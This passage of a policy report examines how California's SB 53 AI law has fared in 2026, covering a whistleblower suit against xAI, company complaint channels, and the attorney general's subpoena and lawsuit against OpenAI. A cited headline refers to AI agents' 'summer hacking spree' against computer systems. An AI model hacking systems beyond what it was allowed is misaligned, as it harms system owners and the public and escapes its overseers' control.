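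A lawsuit against xAI will not test the new section either. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, reports that Devin Kim sued the company in June 2026. xAI had dismissed Kim in September 2025, days before a planned presentation to its leaders about AI safety. That was more than three months before SB 53 took effect, and the summary discusses California's older whistleblower law.

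Companies have also volunteered some information about their internal complaints channels. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was about to publish one in late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Meta and Alphabet did not answer questions about whether they would do the same. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy because complaints went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI had not committed to publishing figures on the number of complaints or their outcomes, which outsiders need to judge whether the channel works.

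### Enforcement, outside review and cost

There is no public record of a civil penalty under SB 53. After the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed.

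On November 16, Bonta announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering public and private computer systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims. Even without SB 53, California could have sued over deception or over public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms the community at large. The suit is early support for Ball's prediction that courts would apply existing law to AI. The published frameworks could still help the state, because a court could compare the safety promises in them with the company's conduct.

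The sequence of events also supports an objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argued before the law took effect that "mere transparency is insufficient". Bonta began the investigation after OpenAI itself revealed the breach. No official inspection found the problem, and California has no independent compliance audits that might have. The closest substitutes in 2026 were the Midas Project's reading of public documents and METR and Redwood's six days inside OpenAI.

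No reliable figures are available on what SB 53 has cost developers, but their behaviour suggests that the largest can easily afford it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, now wanted California to strengthen the law. One expert thought OpenAI might partly be trying to hold back competitors and look responsible after the Hugging Face breach. Wanting to hold back competitors would be consistent with the law costing OpenAI little, since a company gains most from rules it can afford more easily than its rivals can. The law's $500 million revenue test currently exempts startups from most of its duties, so the danger to competition would come mainly from new requirements that applied to smaller companies.
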